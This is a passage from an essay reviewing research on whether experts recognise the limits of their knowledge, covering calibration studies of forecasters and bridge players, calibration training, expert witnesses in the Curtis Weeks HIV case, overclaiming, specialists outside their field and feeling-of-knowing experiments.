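A third view accepts that experts often fail gracefully, but attributes this mostly to prompt feedback, which teaches them how often they are right, and to other people, who catch many of the remaining errors. It gives less credit to experts' private sense of their own limits. This view treats Linus Pauling's case as typical, because medical researchers corrected his claims about vitamin C and he did not correct them himself.

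If this view is right, how well experts know their limits should depend on the feedback their work provides. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, reports little or no overconfidence among expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US National Weather Service forecasters, and notes that all of them regularly learn how their judgements turned out. By contrast, a review by Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, lists clinical psychologists and judges of maize among the experts whom researchers have found to be poorly calibrated.

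### Forecasters and bridge players

The National Weather Service has attached probabilities to its rain forecasts since 1965, so its forecasters have had a lot of practice at estimating them. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, tested four of these forecasters in Denver on a less familiar task: giving probabilities for the next high and low temperatures, which the service forecast to the public without probabilities. They did this whenever they were on public forecasting duty between August 1972 and March 1973. They had an average of 26 years of forecasting experience, according to a fuller account in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974).

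Two of the forecasters gave a temperature range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true temperature, and a wider range for 75%. Over 132 forecasts, the narrower ranges contained the true temperature 45% of the time and the wider ones 73%. Most people do far worse. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) report in *Calibration of Probabilities* that when people give ranges that should miss the true value 2% of the time, they typically miss it 20% to 50% of the time.

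The other two forecasters had to use ranges of a fixed width, 5 or 9 degrees Fahrenheit, and say how likely each was to contain the temperature. Their probabilities were considerably too high. With only two people in each group, the difference may reflect the individuals, but it may also mean that even experienced forecasters are well calibrated only when the question is asked in a form that suits them.

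The two successful forecasters were also better at calibration than at discrimination. They knew how large their errors usually were, but they were not nearly as good at telling which forecasts would have the large ones. Murphy and Winkler expected larger errors when the pair gave wider ranges, but found no strong relationship.

A contract in bridge is a pair's commitment to win a certain number of tricks, and the players find out within minutes whether they have succeeded. In a 1987 study, Gideon Keren asked players how likely contracts were to succeed. Experts were very well calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident. Amateurs see the result just as quickly, so prompt feedback alone can't be enough to produce good calibration. The experts had seen many more results and knew more about the game.

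A later study of bridge, *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), is less favourable to the view. Competitive players predicted their results before each session and received feedback afterwards. Their predictions were still overconfident, even though they knew how good they were compared with the other players and remembered their past results without bias.

The pattern across professions fits the feedback view, but it could have other causes, because none of this research assigned people at random to careers with or without feedback. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought it was unclear whether forecasters' good calibration came from training, experience, special instructions or the quantities they were predicting.

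### What makes a task learnable

Wright and colleagues use the term "learnability" for how easily people can learn to make valid probability judgements in a given task. Learnability depends on the amount and complexity of the information, on whether events follow a model that people can grasp, and perhaps most of all on whether people find out what happened. This resembles Kahneman and Klein's test for when to trust an intuition.

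Feedback can also mislead experts. Wright and colleagues repeat an example from the psychologist Hillel Einhorn about a busy waiter who guesses which customers will tip well and serves them better. The neglected customers' poor tips seem to confirm his guess, but the bad service may have caused them. A weather forecaster does not have this problem, because the forecast does not affect the rain.

People also have to pay attention to the feedback. Wright and colleagues describe a study in which blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week, were no better calibrated than other people about how often certain hands occur. The researchers attributed this to the dealers having no reason to care. Forecasters do have a reason, because people use their forecasts and complain about them.

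Years of experience are a poor guide to whether to trust an expert's confidence. A dealer and a forecaster may have worked for equally long and seen just as many outcomes, but only the forecaster has had to predict them and answer for the predictions.

### Why the lesson may not travel

Feedback might sharpen people's sense of which answers are right, or it might only teach them which number to attach to the feeling they already have. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) thought that much of people's poor calibration came from attaching the wrong number. In their data, people were right more often when they gave higher probabilities, so they had some sense of which answers were right. Training might teach them to translate that sense into more accurate probabilities.

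The hypothetical tax lawyer might learn in this way that a particular level of confidence means a 90% chance of being right about tax law. In patent law, the same level of confidence might mean only a 55% chance, and the lawyer would have no way to know until someone had checked some of their patent answers.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tested how far calibration training carries over to other tasks. People made 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after every session. They improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment, with three sessions, gave the same pattern.

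The speed of the improvement suggests people were learning a simple correction, such as "lower all your numbers a bit". A follow-up study, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), supports this. It compared 15 of the trained people, 3 to 12 months after their training, with 12 untrained people and eight calibration researchers, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. Everyone answered 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people, and stated how likely each answer was to be right.

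Half of the questions were easy and half were hard. Each person's sensitivity to difficulty was measured as the change in their average confidence between the two halves, divided by the change in their accuracy. A score of 1 means that confidence changed by the same amount as accuracy, and a score of 0 means that confidence did not change.

| | Right answers | Overconfidence | Sensitivity to difficulty |
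|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 68% | +6 points | 0.37 |
| Trained people | 67% | −3 points | 0.30 |
| Calibration researchers | 75% | −7 points | 0.60 |

The trained people were the best calibrated of the three groups, but they were no more sensitive to difficulty than the untrained. Across all the groups, people got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones. With a sensitivity of 0.30, a drop of that size in accuracy lowers confidence by only about 7 points. (The tax lawyer, whose confidence fell by 5 points when accuracy fell by 35, would score 0.14.)

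Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that the trained group had been lucky. They estimated that the group would be best calibrated on a test where it got about 63% right, and it scored 67% on both the last round of training and the new test. On a much harder test, the group would probably have been overconfident.

An expert who enters a new field faces this kind of change in difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff doubted that people could easily learn to adjust for it, because people have no way to judge a question's difficulty apart from how sure they feel of the answer. An expert with a plausible wrong answer will therefore tend to think the question was easy. The calibration researchers did better, perhaps because they knew about the problem, but they also fell well short of 1.

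More recent training studies have had mixed results. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice report that under 30 minutes of training modestly reduced overconfidence among 153 business students forecasting college football. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) found no improvement from either of two kinds of training.

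In the most relevant of the newer studies, *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course lasting three to four hours. The analysts started out overconfident when giving ranges for the populations of cities, and became better calibrated. They started out underconfident when judging whether statements comparing two cities were true, and became more so. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made people less confident in general rather than better at monitoring their own knowledge.

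*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) gives a theoretical reason why working without feedback is risky. Someone who learns the outcome of each question before answering the next can always expect to be well calibrated. Without that feedback, they can expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar questions only if they regard the questions as independent of one another. An expert in a new field usually can't justify that assumption. If a borrowed method gives the wrong answer to the first question, it will probably give the wrong answer to the second, and the expert will get no feedback that would prompt them to drop it.

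### Experts in court

Where experts lack feedback, this view relies on other people to keep them in bounds. Courts are a good place to examine how well that works, because expert witnesses answer one-off questions in public and usually learn the verdict but not whether their answer was right.

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken has proposed that experts who speak outside their field should make clear that they are not giving expert testimony when their audience is likely to think they are, or could reasonably think so. For example, a chemist discussing a cancer treatment on television would say that she is speaking as an interested outsider.

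Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, argues that expert witnesses should not make claims outside their field if only a qualified expert could normally make them, even if they label those claims as outside their expertise. US federal law recognises two kinds of witness. Lay witnesses report what they have perceived, such as a man running from the scene of a crime. Expert witnesses may go further because they have specialised knowledge. An opinion on a matter that requires expertise the witness lacks fits neither role.

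Satta also assigns duties to others in the courtroom. Judges should refuse to admit trespassers as experts. Lawyers should not call them, and should object or cross-examine when the other side does. Jurors can treat trespassing as a reason to doubt the testimony, partly because it may mean that no qualified expert was willing to give it. Satta thinks all of these people can often recognise moderate and severe trespassing from a witness's credentials and track record. If so, they can act on it even when the witness has no doubts.

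The main example in Satta's paper is a case where these checks failed. In 1988 Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV, spat twice in a guard's face while trying to escape. Texas prosecuted him for attempted murder, which required an act that could have caused the guard's death, although saliva does not transmit HIV.

The court heard four witnesses as experts on HIV, three of them for the prosecution:

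- Paul Cameron, a psychologist with no medical training, testified that most experts accepted about ten cases of transmission through saliva.
- Lorraine Day, an orthopaedic surgeon who had begun researching AIDS on her own, said that there were documented cases.
- Mark Dowell, an infectious-disease physician, put the possibility at "low but certainly not zero".
- Richard Pollard, who directed research on HIV and appeared for the defence, said that nobody had ever shown such transmission and that the virus in saliva is inactive. He also offered other explanations for the cases that Cameron and Day had cited.

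The jury convicted Weeks. A Texas appeals court upheld the verdict, reasoning that the jury had chosen to believe the witnesses who said transmission was possible, and two federal courts let the conviction stand.

The court did not lack information about these witnesses. Day admitted that she had no formal training in infectious diseases, and the best-qualified of the four contradicted her. The judge could have excluded her and Cameron, and the jury could have discounted them. In Nelson and Narens's terms, monitoring by other people is as useless without control as monitoring by the expert. (Satta notes that Cameron and Day may have testified in bad faith, in which case their own self-knowledge would not have helped either.)

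Checking credentials works best when a witness has moved into a visibly different field, as Cameron and Day had. Dowell is a harder case, because he specialised in infectious diseases but the record shows no HIV research by him. Satta calls this "perhaps a subtle form" of trespassing. Roy Meadow would have passed the check easily, because only one step in his answer lay outside paediatrics. Checking credentials therefore tends to catch the trespassing that experts could most easily notice themselves.

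An opposing expert can catch subtler errors. Pollard knew a fact about saliva that Dowell apparently did not, and Sally Clark's jury also heard an expert object to Meadow's figure, but both juries convicted. A correct objection made in time may therefore not be enough, though we can't judge from such notorious cases how often checks succeed.

### Who has to notice?

One objection to this view is that many outside checks rely on the expert to raise the problem. If a doctor or an expert witness doesn't notice it, nobody else hears about it, so handling their limits well still depends on their own insight.

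The reply is right about some safeguards and wrong about others:

| Safeguard | Who has to start it | Can it work if the expert has no doubt? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling testimony as outside one's field | The witness | No |
| Telling the court that a question is outside one's expertise | The witness | No |
| Refusing to admit an unqualified witness | The judge | Yes |
| Cross-examination | The opposing lawyer | Yes |
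| Evidence from another expert | The opposing side | Yes |

Gerken's guideline is in the first row, so it can't support the claim that outside checks replace self-knowledge. Satta's principle also requires witnesses to restrain themselves, but judges and lawyers have duties that reinforce it.

Someone still has to notice the problem in the last three rows, but it can be a person with the right training and no stake in the answer. The difficulty is involving such a person. In a trial, the opposing side has a motive to find one, if it can afford to. An expert who gives an opinion in a newspaper column usually has no opponent, and the people who could correct the opinion may never read it. The case for outside checks is therefore much stronger for experts in institutions that routinely impose them than for experts in general.

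Experts may also be more cautious when they expect to be checked. Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of more than 2,000 forecasts by intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. Related work found that they were most underconfident where they were likely to face the most pressure to account for their judgements. Feedback is unlikely to explain this, because analysts rarely get it promptly. But general caution can lead to unnecessary hedging, which makes a forecast less useful to the person who has to act on it.

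The feedback view also allows for private insight. A forecaster who is right about half the time when she says 50% knows something about her own knowledge, however she learned it. Wright and colleagues write that experts can surely tell the types of question they can answer from those they can't. The disagreement is over how far such insight extends. If experts have a general sense of their limits, their confidence should fall about as much as their accuracy when they answer questions from a neighbouring field, even if they have never had feedback on their answers there. If they have mainly learned how reliable their feelings of certainty are in their own field, their confidence should fall less than their accuracy.

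## Whether confidence falls when experts leave their field

If the first view is right and experts sense their limits, their confidence should fall about as much as their accuracy when they change fields. It should fall less if the feedback view is right, and hardly at all if expertise makes its own limits hard to see.

The best test is to ask the same people questions from inside and outside their field, and to record how sure they are and how often they are right. Most researchers instead compare specialists with laypeople on a single subject, which is easier. That shows how sure the outsiders are, but not how sure they would have been in their own field.

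### Physics students and music students

*Inexpert calibration of comprehension* (Glenberg and Epstein, 1987) reports one of the few tests of the better kind. Its 70 participants came from a university community, and nearly all had taken at least two courses in either physics or music theory. Some had taken as many as 11 in physics or 15 in music. So "expert" here means a student with a few courses, or at most a degree's worth.

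Over two sessions, each student read 32 one-paragraph introductory texts, half on physics and half on music. One music text explained the theory of organic unity, which holds that every part of a good composition is as essential as a part of the body. After reading 16 texts, the students saw each title again and rated, from 1 to 6, their confidence that they could judge whether an inference from that text was true or false. Then they judged one such inference.

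Confidence followed coursework. Each extra music course went with a rise of 0.10 points in confidence on the music texts and a fall of 0.08 on the physics texts. Each extra physics course went with a rise of 0.16 on physics and a fall of 0.13 on music. Glenberg and Epstein's equations also predict accuracy, so we can work out what they imply for two imaginary students who have each taken five courses in one subject and none in the other:

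| | Confidence, own subject | Confidence, other subject | Right answers, own subject | Right answers, other subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics student | 5.3 | 4.1 | 86% | 72% |
| Music student | 5.2 | 4.1 | 71% | 72% |

Both students are much less confident in the other's subject. For the physics student this makes sense, since accuracy falls by 14 points. The music student's confidence falls almost as far, but accuracy doesn't fall at all, because the physics questions were easier on average. The students seem to have reacted to the name of the subject, whether or not they would do worse in it.

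Glenberg and Epstein also asked whether each student was more confident about the texts on which they would succeed. They call this calibration, but here it is called discrimination. Their measure, gamma, uses only pairs of texts where a student was more confident about one and got only one right. It is the share of these pairs in which the student was more confident about the text they got right, minus the share in which they were more confident about the one they got wrong. A gamma of 1 is perfect, and a gamma of 0 is no better than chance.

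The average gamma was 0.06 within music and 0.02 within physics, neither reliably different from zero. When Glenberg and Epstein pooled all 32 texts, it rose to 0.20, which was reliably above zero. So students had some idea which subject they would do better in, but almost no idea which texts within a subject they would do poorly on.

To explain this, Glenberg and Epstein proposed that students classified themselves as physics people or music people and based their ratings on that. To test the idea, they replaced each student's 32 ratings with two numbers, one for every music text and one for every physics text, both calculated from the courses the student had taken. These numbers predicted the students' successes about as well as their real ratings did, with an average gamma of 0.22.

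On this account, people can tell they have left their field without checking what they know about the question in front of them. They will be right when the subject has a clear name and they really are worse at it, but they can't use this method to recognize a hard case within their field.

The students judged themselves more accurately after they had tried a question. When they rated how sure they were of the answer they had just given, their gammas were 0.42 in music and 0.36 in physics, regardless of how many courses they had taken. A student who tries to judge an inference can find that nothing relevant comes to mind, which they could not have learned from the title. But when the students then rated their chances on a second question about the same text, the gammas dropped back to 0.06 and 0.02. Glenberg and Epstein think the students had gone back to classifying themselves.

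They also point out that their experiment encouraged this. The students knew they had been chosen for their courses, and the texts alternated between two subjects with little in common. An economist asked about the psychology of saving has no such reminder.

### The baseball study

The paper became well known for a different finding, that experts were worse than novices at judging their understanding of their own subject. On the physics texts, the equations predict a gamma of 0.32 for students with no physics courses and an average number of music courses, but only 0.02 for students with an average number of both. Jee, Wiley and Griffin wrote in *Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension* (2006) that more than 100 later publications had cited the finding and that they knew of no replication.

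Jee and colleagues objected that Glenberg and Epstein had shown that physics courses had a different effect on the physics texts than on the music texts, but not that the effect on the physics texts differed from zero. They also objected that music courses showed no such pattern, and that each text had only one true-or-false question per rating, which a student who understood nothing would get right half the time.

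The first of these applies to the confidence ratings too. Glenberg and Epstein tested whether coursework changed confidence in the two subjects by different amounts. The safest conclusion is that coursework shifted confidence towards the student's own subject. It is less certain that it lowered confidence in the other. The objection about single questions is weaker than it looks, because the students' confidence in answers they had already given predicted success on the same questions, so the questions can't have been too noisy to show anything.

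Jee and colleagues then ran their own version with undergraduates in Chicago, 98 of whom gave usable data. The students read five texts about baseball and five on general subjects, predicted how many of five questions about each text they could answer, and then answered them. Their scores on a 45-item quiz of baseball knowledge ranged from close to zero to above 40. Griffin, Jee and Wiley published the study in full in 2009.

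Students who knew more about baseball were no better or worse at telling which baseball texts they had understood (the correlation was −0.08, indistinguishable from zero). However, their predicted scores were slightly closer to their actual scores.

The paper also gives better evidence on whether confidence falls far enough. Its correlations and spreads imply that, from the fans to the people who knew nothing about baseball, predictions fell by about 1.2 questions for every one-question fall in scores. On a comparable measure, the figure for Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's calibration researchers was only 0.6. On average the students underestimated their scores, predicting 2.5 right answers per baseball text and getting 3.1.

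These were different people, not the same people moving between fields. Baseball is also an unusually easy case, a bit like calculus in Schneier and Sanders's essay, because people who don't follow it know they don't. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people who know little inevitably overrate themselves. When a subject is clearly outside their knowledge, they may even expect to do worse than they actually do.

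### How sure people are when they are wrong

Averages can hide confident wrong answers, which are the ones that do the damage. J. V. Bradley studied these in a 1981 experiment that Glenberg and Epstein summarise. Undergraduates ranked 12 subjects by how much they knew about each, took a short test in all of them, and rated their confidence in every answer. They did better in the subjects they had ranked higher, but they were also more confident in their wrong answers there.

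The same students were therefore least sure of their mistakes in the subjects they knew least about, as the first view would predict. The problem was that they were more confident in their mistakes in their best subjects. The "experts" in Bradley's paper, *Overconfidence in ignorant experts*, were undergraduates who judged their own strengths.

Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, compared experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Participants answered questions and said how sure they were of each answer. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their right answers, but they were at least as confident as the nonexperts in their wrong answers. Both groups scored about equally low on a standard measure of discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

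People can be less overconfident overall and still be no less sure of their mistakes. The hypothetical tax lawyer was overconfident only in patent law, but stated 90% confidence in the wrong tax answers and 85% in the wrong patent ones. A wrong tax answer therefore came with slightly less warning, though there were fewer of them. Templeton Foundation's *The overconfidence game* explains Han and Dunning's results the same way: the experts looked less overconfident because they got more answers right and were correctly confident in those.

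Some of this may come from the questions. The American Council on Science and Health's *‘Trust Me, I'm an Expert’* reprints one about whether a result of p = 0.03 means that the null hypothesis (the assumption that there is no real effect) has a 3% chance of being true. It doesn't, but people who have taken a statistics course often think it does. Someone who has never heard of a p-value has to guess and may feel unsure, while a psychologist who has used the wrong definition for years has good reason to feel sure. Experts get few questions wrong, and those may mostly be questions like this one, where they have learned a wrong answer.

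Han and Dunning tested experts only in their own fields and used other people as the nonexperts. If a climate scientist moved to investment and behaved like the nonexperts there, she would make more mistakes and be no more confident in each one. We don't know whether she would behave like them, because she would arrive with a scientist's opinion of herself, which the nonexperts did not necessarily have.

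### Claiming to know what doesn't exist

Researchers can study that opinion separately from knowledge by asking people about things that don't exist. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning did this in five studies with a total of 570 participants, published in 2015. According to the British Psychological Society, people rated how familiar they were with terms from a subject such as finance or biology. Some of the terms were made up, such as "pre-rated stocks" and "meta-toxin". Anyone who claims to know about pre-rated stocks is overclaiming, however much they know about finance.

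The more people thought they knew about a subject in general, the more likely they were to claim knowledge of the invented terms, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*. That correlation might mean only that some people claim a lot of everything, but one of the studies also changed how knowledgeable people felt, without teaching them much, by giving some an easy geography quiz and others a difficult one. Those who took the easy quiz were more likely to say they knew places that don't exist, according to the summary reproduced in Bownds's *Overclaiming* (2015).

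People who know a lot usually also think they know a lot, which makes it hard to tell what real expertise does. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, separated the two and found that true expertise made overclaiming less likely, while self-perceived expertise made it more likely. True expertise also reduced overclaiming more among people who thought highly of their own knowledge. The people most likely to overclaim were therefore those who rated their expertise highly but had little of it.

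An expert who has just entered a new field could easily be one of them, if they carry over the feeling of being knowledgeable from their old field. A few easy successes could strengthen that feeling, as the quiz did.

A later paper reports seven studies in which people saw invented terms next to real ones, according to its summary in OBHDP (2025), the newsletter of a journal on organisational behaviour. People were more likely to claim to know an invented finance term when it appeared beside "bond" and "debt" than when it appeared beside "hurdle rate" and "realized volatility". Recognising the easy terms led them to conclude that they knew about finance and so probably knew the invented term too. Experts may make the same mistake with questions from a neighbouring field, which often use words they know from their own.

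This argument has a gap, though, because people in these studies judged their own knowledge of the same subject as the invented terms. As far as the published summaries show, nobody tested whether feeling expert in chemistry makes people claim knowledge of medicine. People who feel expert in chemistry might just as well say that medicine is not their subject, as the physics students in effect did about music.

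### IT professionals and wider guesses

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, compared 43 information technology (IT) professionals with 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. The professionals were 37 years old on average and worked, or had recently worked, for companies such as Hewlett-Packard and IBM. Everyone answered 20 questions about the IT industry and 20 about the university, so each group was expert on only half the questions. This design largely controls for differences between the groups in age, education and general boldness.

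For each question, participants gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the true value. One question asked what percentage of the university's students in 2001 came from San Diego. The instructions told participants to expect the true value to fall outside their range about four times in 40 questions.

They missed far more often than that in both subjects. On questions that asked for a percentage, people's ranges contained the truth 44% of the time in their own subject and 41% of the time in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Their guesses were further from the truth in the unfamiliar subject, but their ranges were also wider, by about enough to make up for it.

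The professionals' confidence fell roughly as far as their accuracy, which supports the first view. But it was much too high to begin with, and they were no better at judging the limits of their knowledge about their own industry than about a university most of them had never attended. A person who knew nothing could probably have come close to 90% on the percentage questions by answering "5 to 95" every time.

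People did worse on the questions that asked for a quantity. Their ranges contained the true value 43% of the time in their own subject and 36% in the other. Their guesses in the unfamiliar subject were again further off, but this time their ranges were not wider to match. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to the size of the numbers. The true values averaged more than 27 billion on the IT questions, against about 12,000 on the university questions, and students who had no idea of the scale gave ranges that were far too narrow. They suspect that this was an exception, but it could also be common in practice, because someone new to a field often doesn't know how large the numbers there can get.

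In a second experiment, 136 other students at the university predicted the results for the percentage questions. They expected outsiders' ranges to contain the truth 48% of the time, close to the actual 41%. They expected 75% for experts, but the actual figure was 44%. If other audiences are like these students, they already discount what experts say about other people's fields but trust experts too much in their own.

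The experiment provides limited evidence about professional judgement for two reasons. The questions were about facts that nobody in the IT industry estimates for a living, and a question about student numbers in San Diego was obviously not about computers.

### Doctors outside their specialty

Patients don't always see the right specialist. Hashem, Chi and Friedman (2003), in *Medical errors as a result of specialization*, tested how specialists diagnose cases outside their specialty. They gave four patient cases each to 32 board-certified physicians from four subspecialties of internal medicine, and analysed what the doctors said as they reasoned aloud. The researchers expected that doctors would tend to diagnose a case from outside their specialty as if it fell within it.

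The results seemed to support this. The doctors came up with more diagnoses from their own specialty than from outside it, and thought those diagnoses more probable. Hashem and colleagues describe them as trying to "pull" cases towards their specialty.

The experiments with students looked for a different kind of failure. A physics student given a text on organic unity knows at once that it isn't physics. But a heart specialist may mistake a breathless patient's lung disease for heart disease, and so not realize that the case is outside her field.

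Heart specialists' tendency to favor heart diagnoses may be partly reasonable. Most of their patients come to them because another doctor already suspects a heart problem, so a heart diagnosis is more likely in their clinics. The habit misleads them when patients haven't been selected this way, as in an experiment. The study was also small, and the probability a doctor gives to a heart diagnosis is not quite the same as her confidence in her final answer. Even so, it is the closest of these studies to the situation that worries people, because it gave qualified specialists realistic problems and they had to notice for themselves when a case fell outside their specialty.

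### Forecasters outside their region

The largest comparison of experts inside and outside their specialty comes from politics. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts for almost 20 years. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, describes a typical question as having three possible outcomes, such as a government keeping, losing or strengthening its position at the next election. The forecasters divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely they thought each was. Tetlock scored the forecasts on calibration and discrimination.

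In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that his major finding was that political experts are "pretty seriously overconfident". Their overconfidence did not come mainly from straying outside their field. Menand's review of the book for *The New Yorker*, *EVERYBODY’S AN EXPERT*, reports that specialists were not significantly more reliable than non-specialists about the region the specialists studied. Tetlock wrote that extra knowledge stopped helping "disconcertingly quickly", and that academic specialists were probably no better at interpreting events than attentive readers of *The New York Times*.

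If forecasters are equally accurate inside and outside their field, they have no reason to be less confident outside it. They should be more modest everywhere, though this may be hardest inside their field. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, summarises the book as finding that experts exaggerated the chances of rare events more than forecasters from other specialties did. This second-hand account is weak evidence, but it fits the results on wrong answers from Bradley and from Han and Dunning. Knowing a lot about a country makes it easier to tell a detailed story about how its government might fall.

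Collins notes an objection from the economist Bryan Caplan that Tetlock's questions were hard. An expert on Russia knows many facts about Russia that an expert on Brazil doesn't, and a test of those facts would have shown a large difference. But Tetlock asked about the future, and the extra knowledge may not have helped anyone predict it. The finding therefore applies best to questions that even the right specialist can't answer reliably. It doesn't show what happens when a chemist takes on a medical question that doctors have settled.

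### Which experts and which kind of confidence

Only the three studies of IT workers, doctors and political forecasters tested professionals outside their own specialty. Glenberg and Epstein, Bradley, and Jee and colleagues tested students. Han and Dunning tested real experts, but not outside their field. The results of the overclaiming studies depend on how people rated themselves as well as on what they knew.

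*Are experts overconfident?* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2023) reviews research from several disciplines and finds that the answer depends on how researchers define "overconfidence" and "expert". Some researchers define experts by experience, some by their score on a knowledge test, and some by a job title or degree.

| Meaning of overconfidence | What the review found |
|---|---|
| Giving ranges that are too narrow | Experts do this under every definition of "expert", and so does everyone else |
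| Thinking one's judgements are right more often than they are | Typical of people who are experts by experience or by title; mixed results for experts by knowledge |
| Thinking one is better than one's peers | Few studies, mostly of experts by knowledge, who tend to underrate themselves |
| Acting unwisely or predicting badly, as economists measure it | Experts are overconfident |

McKenzie and colleagues found no difference between experts and outsiders, while Han and Dunning found experts less overconfident, because the two studies measured confidence differently. McKenzie and colleagues asked for ranges, which nearly everybody makes too narrow. Han and Dunning asked people how likely their answers were to be right, a measure that favors those who know more answers. Experts may still be overconfident even though they have been found to underrate themselves against their peers, because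 Moore and Healy found that people can do that and still overestimate their own scores.

The row about being right matters most for someone who changes fields. Experts whom researchers identified by experience or title reliably overrated their own judgements, while results were mixed for those identified by a test of knowledge. The studies in the review did not look at people changing fields, so applying these results to them is a guess. But a chemistry professor who starts giving medical advice may be prone to the same overconfidence, because she keeps her title and years of experience but lacks the relevant knowledge.

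## What tells a person that something is unfamiliar

The physics and music students lost confidence when they saw the name of the other subject, while the doctors studied by Hashem and colleagues tended to favour diagnoses from their own specialty even in other specialties' cases. To explain why experts notice unfamiliarity in one situation and not in another, we need to know what people rely on when they judge whether they know something. Psychologists have studied this for about 60 years, but mostly by asking students general-knowledge questions or having them memorise words, so applying the results to experts is an extrapolation.

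*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) introduced the standard method for testing this feeling. A person first tries to recall the answer to a question, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. If they can't, they predict whether they would recognise it. They then choose from several options, such as Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter (an example from Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984). In Hart's two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, the predictions were fairly accurate, so people who could not recall an answer still had some idea whether it was in their memory.

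Hart thought people have an internal monitor that detects whether an answer is stored in memory, so they don't search for one that isn't. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this monitor to a computer's list of files, which shows whether a file exists without opening it. If people had such a list, experts could sense their limits in any field, because answers they didn't know would be missing from it.

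Koriat and many other researchers think that people have no such list and instead infer from clues that they know something. These inferences are usually right, but they can be wrong.

### Familiar terms in a new question

One clue is how familiar the terms of the question are. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, showed people two-digit addition and multiplication problems and gave them 850 milliseconds to choose between recalling the answer and calculating it, which was too short for anyone to find the answer first. They then had 1.4 seconds to start answering if they chose to recall, or 20 seconds if they chose to calculate. Correct answers from memory earned much more than calculated ones. Many of the problems were repeated, so people gradually learned the answers, and they usually chose well.

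People who had often seen 25 + 39 became more likely to think they knew the answers to new problems that shared some of its numbers, such as 25 + 46 or 25 × 39. When only the operation had changed, they chose to recall the answer as often as they did for the original problem, although they had never learned the new answer.

They may have quickly recalled the old answer, 64, and mistaken it for the new one. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, tested this with special problems that usually vanished from the screen as soon as people had chosen whether to recall or calculate the answer. The 20 people whose data they analysed saw these problems many times but seldom saw or worked out an answer. They knew the answer only about 10% of the time, compared with 26% for ordinary problems. But they were equally likely to choose recall for either kind of problem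 when they had spent the same total time on it, so seeing the question repeatedly was enough to make them feel that they knew the answer.

Schunn and colleagues explain this with a model in which memory is a network of nodes. Each number, operator and whole problem has a node, and links connect a problem to its parts and to its answer. A node's strength is B = c Σ tᵢ⁻ᵈ, where tᵢ is the time since the i-th encounter with the item, and c and d are constants. Each encounter adds strength, which fades quickly at first and then slowly. When someone sees 25 × 39, activation spreads from 25 and 39 to the node for 25 + 39, and the person's feeling of knowing depends on how active that node becomes. The answer's node plays no part in the judgement. In their second experiment, familiarity still had this effect a day later.

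The clue normally works well because people who have often seen a problem have usually seen its answer too. In the first experiment, the average gamma between people's choices and what they could actually recall was 0.82 for multiplication and 0.87 for an invented operation. (The students who judged texts on physics and music averaged close to zero within each subject.)

An expert's own field is similar, because experts learn its terms and answers together over years of work. In a neighbouring field, they may have learned the terms without the answers. For example, our hypothetical tax lawyer might have seen the words "patent", "licence" and "royalty" in hundreds of files about taxing patent income, but never had to decide whether a patent was valid.

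In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe similarly separated the feeling of knowing from knowledge, using pairs of words. When people had earlier rated the first word of a pair for pleasantness, they felt surer that they would recognise the second but were no better at recalling it.

The same trick also affects whether people answer. In the first four experiments of *Cue familiarity and 'don't know' responding in episodic memory tasks* (Hanczakowski, Pasek and colleagues), people asked to pick out the second word of a pair were four to seven percentage points less likely to answer "don't know" if they had already rated the first. Their answers were about as accurate as for other pairs, so the false familiarity did little harm. But these people had studied every pair, whereas an expert in a new field has fewer correct answers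 to give.

### How much comes to mind

Koriat proposed a different clue, which is how much comes to mind when a person searches for the answer. He had 30 students memorise four-letter strings, such as FKDR, each shown for one second. After naming colours for 18 seconds, the students reported as many letters as they could. They then predicted their chance of picking the string out of a list of eight, before trying to do so.

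| Letters reported | Average prediction | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 12% |
| 1 | 21% | 53% |
| 2 | 40% | 51% |
| 3 | 64% | 70% |
| 4 | 88% | 90% |

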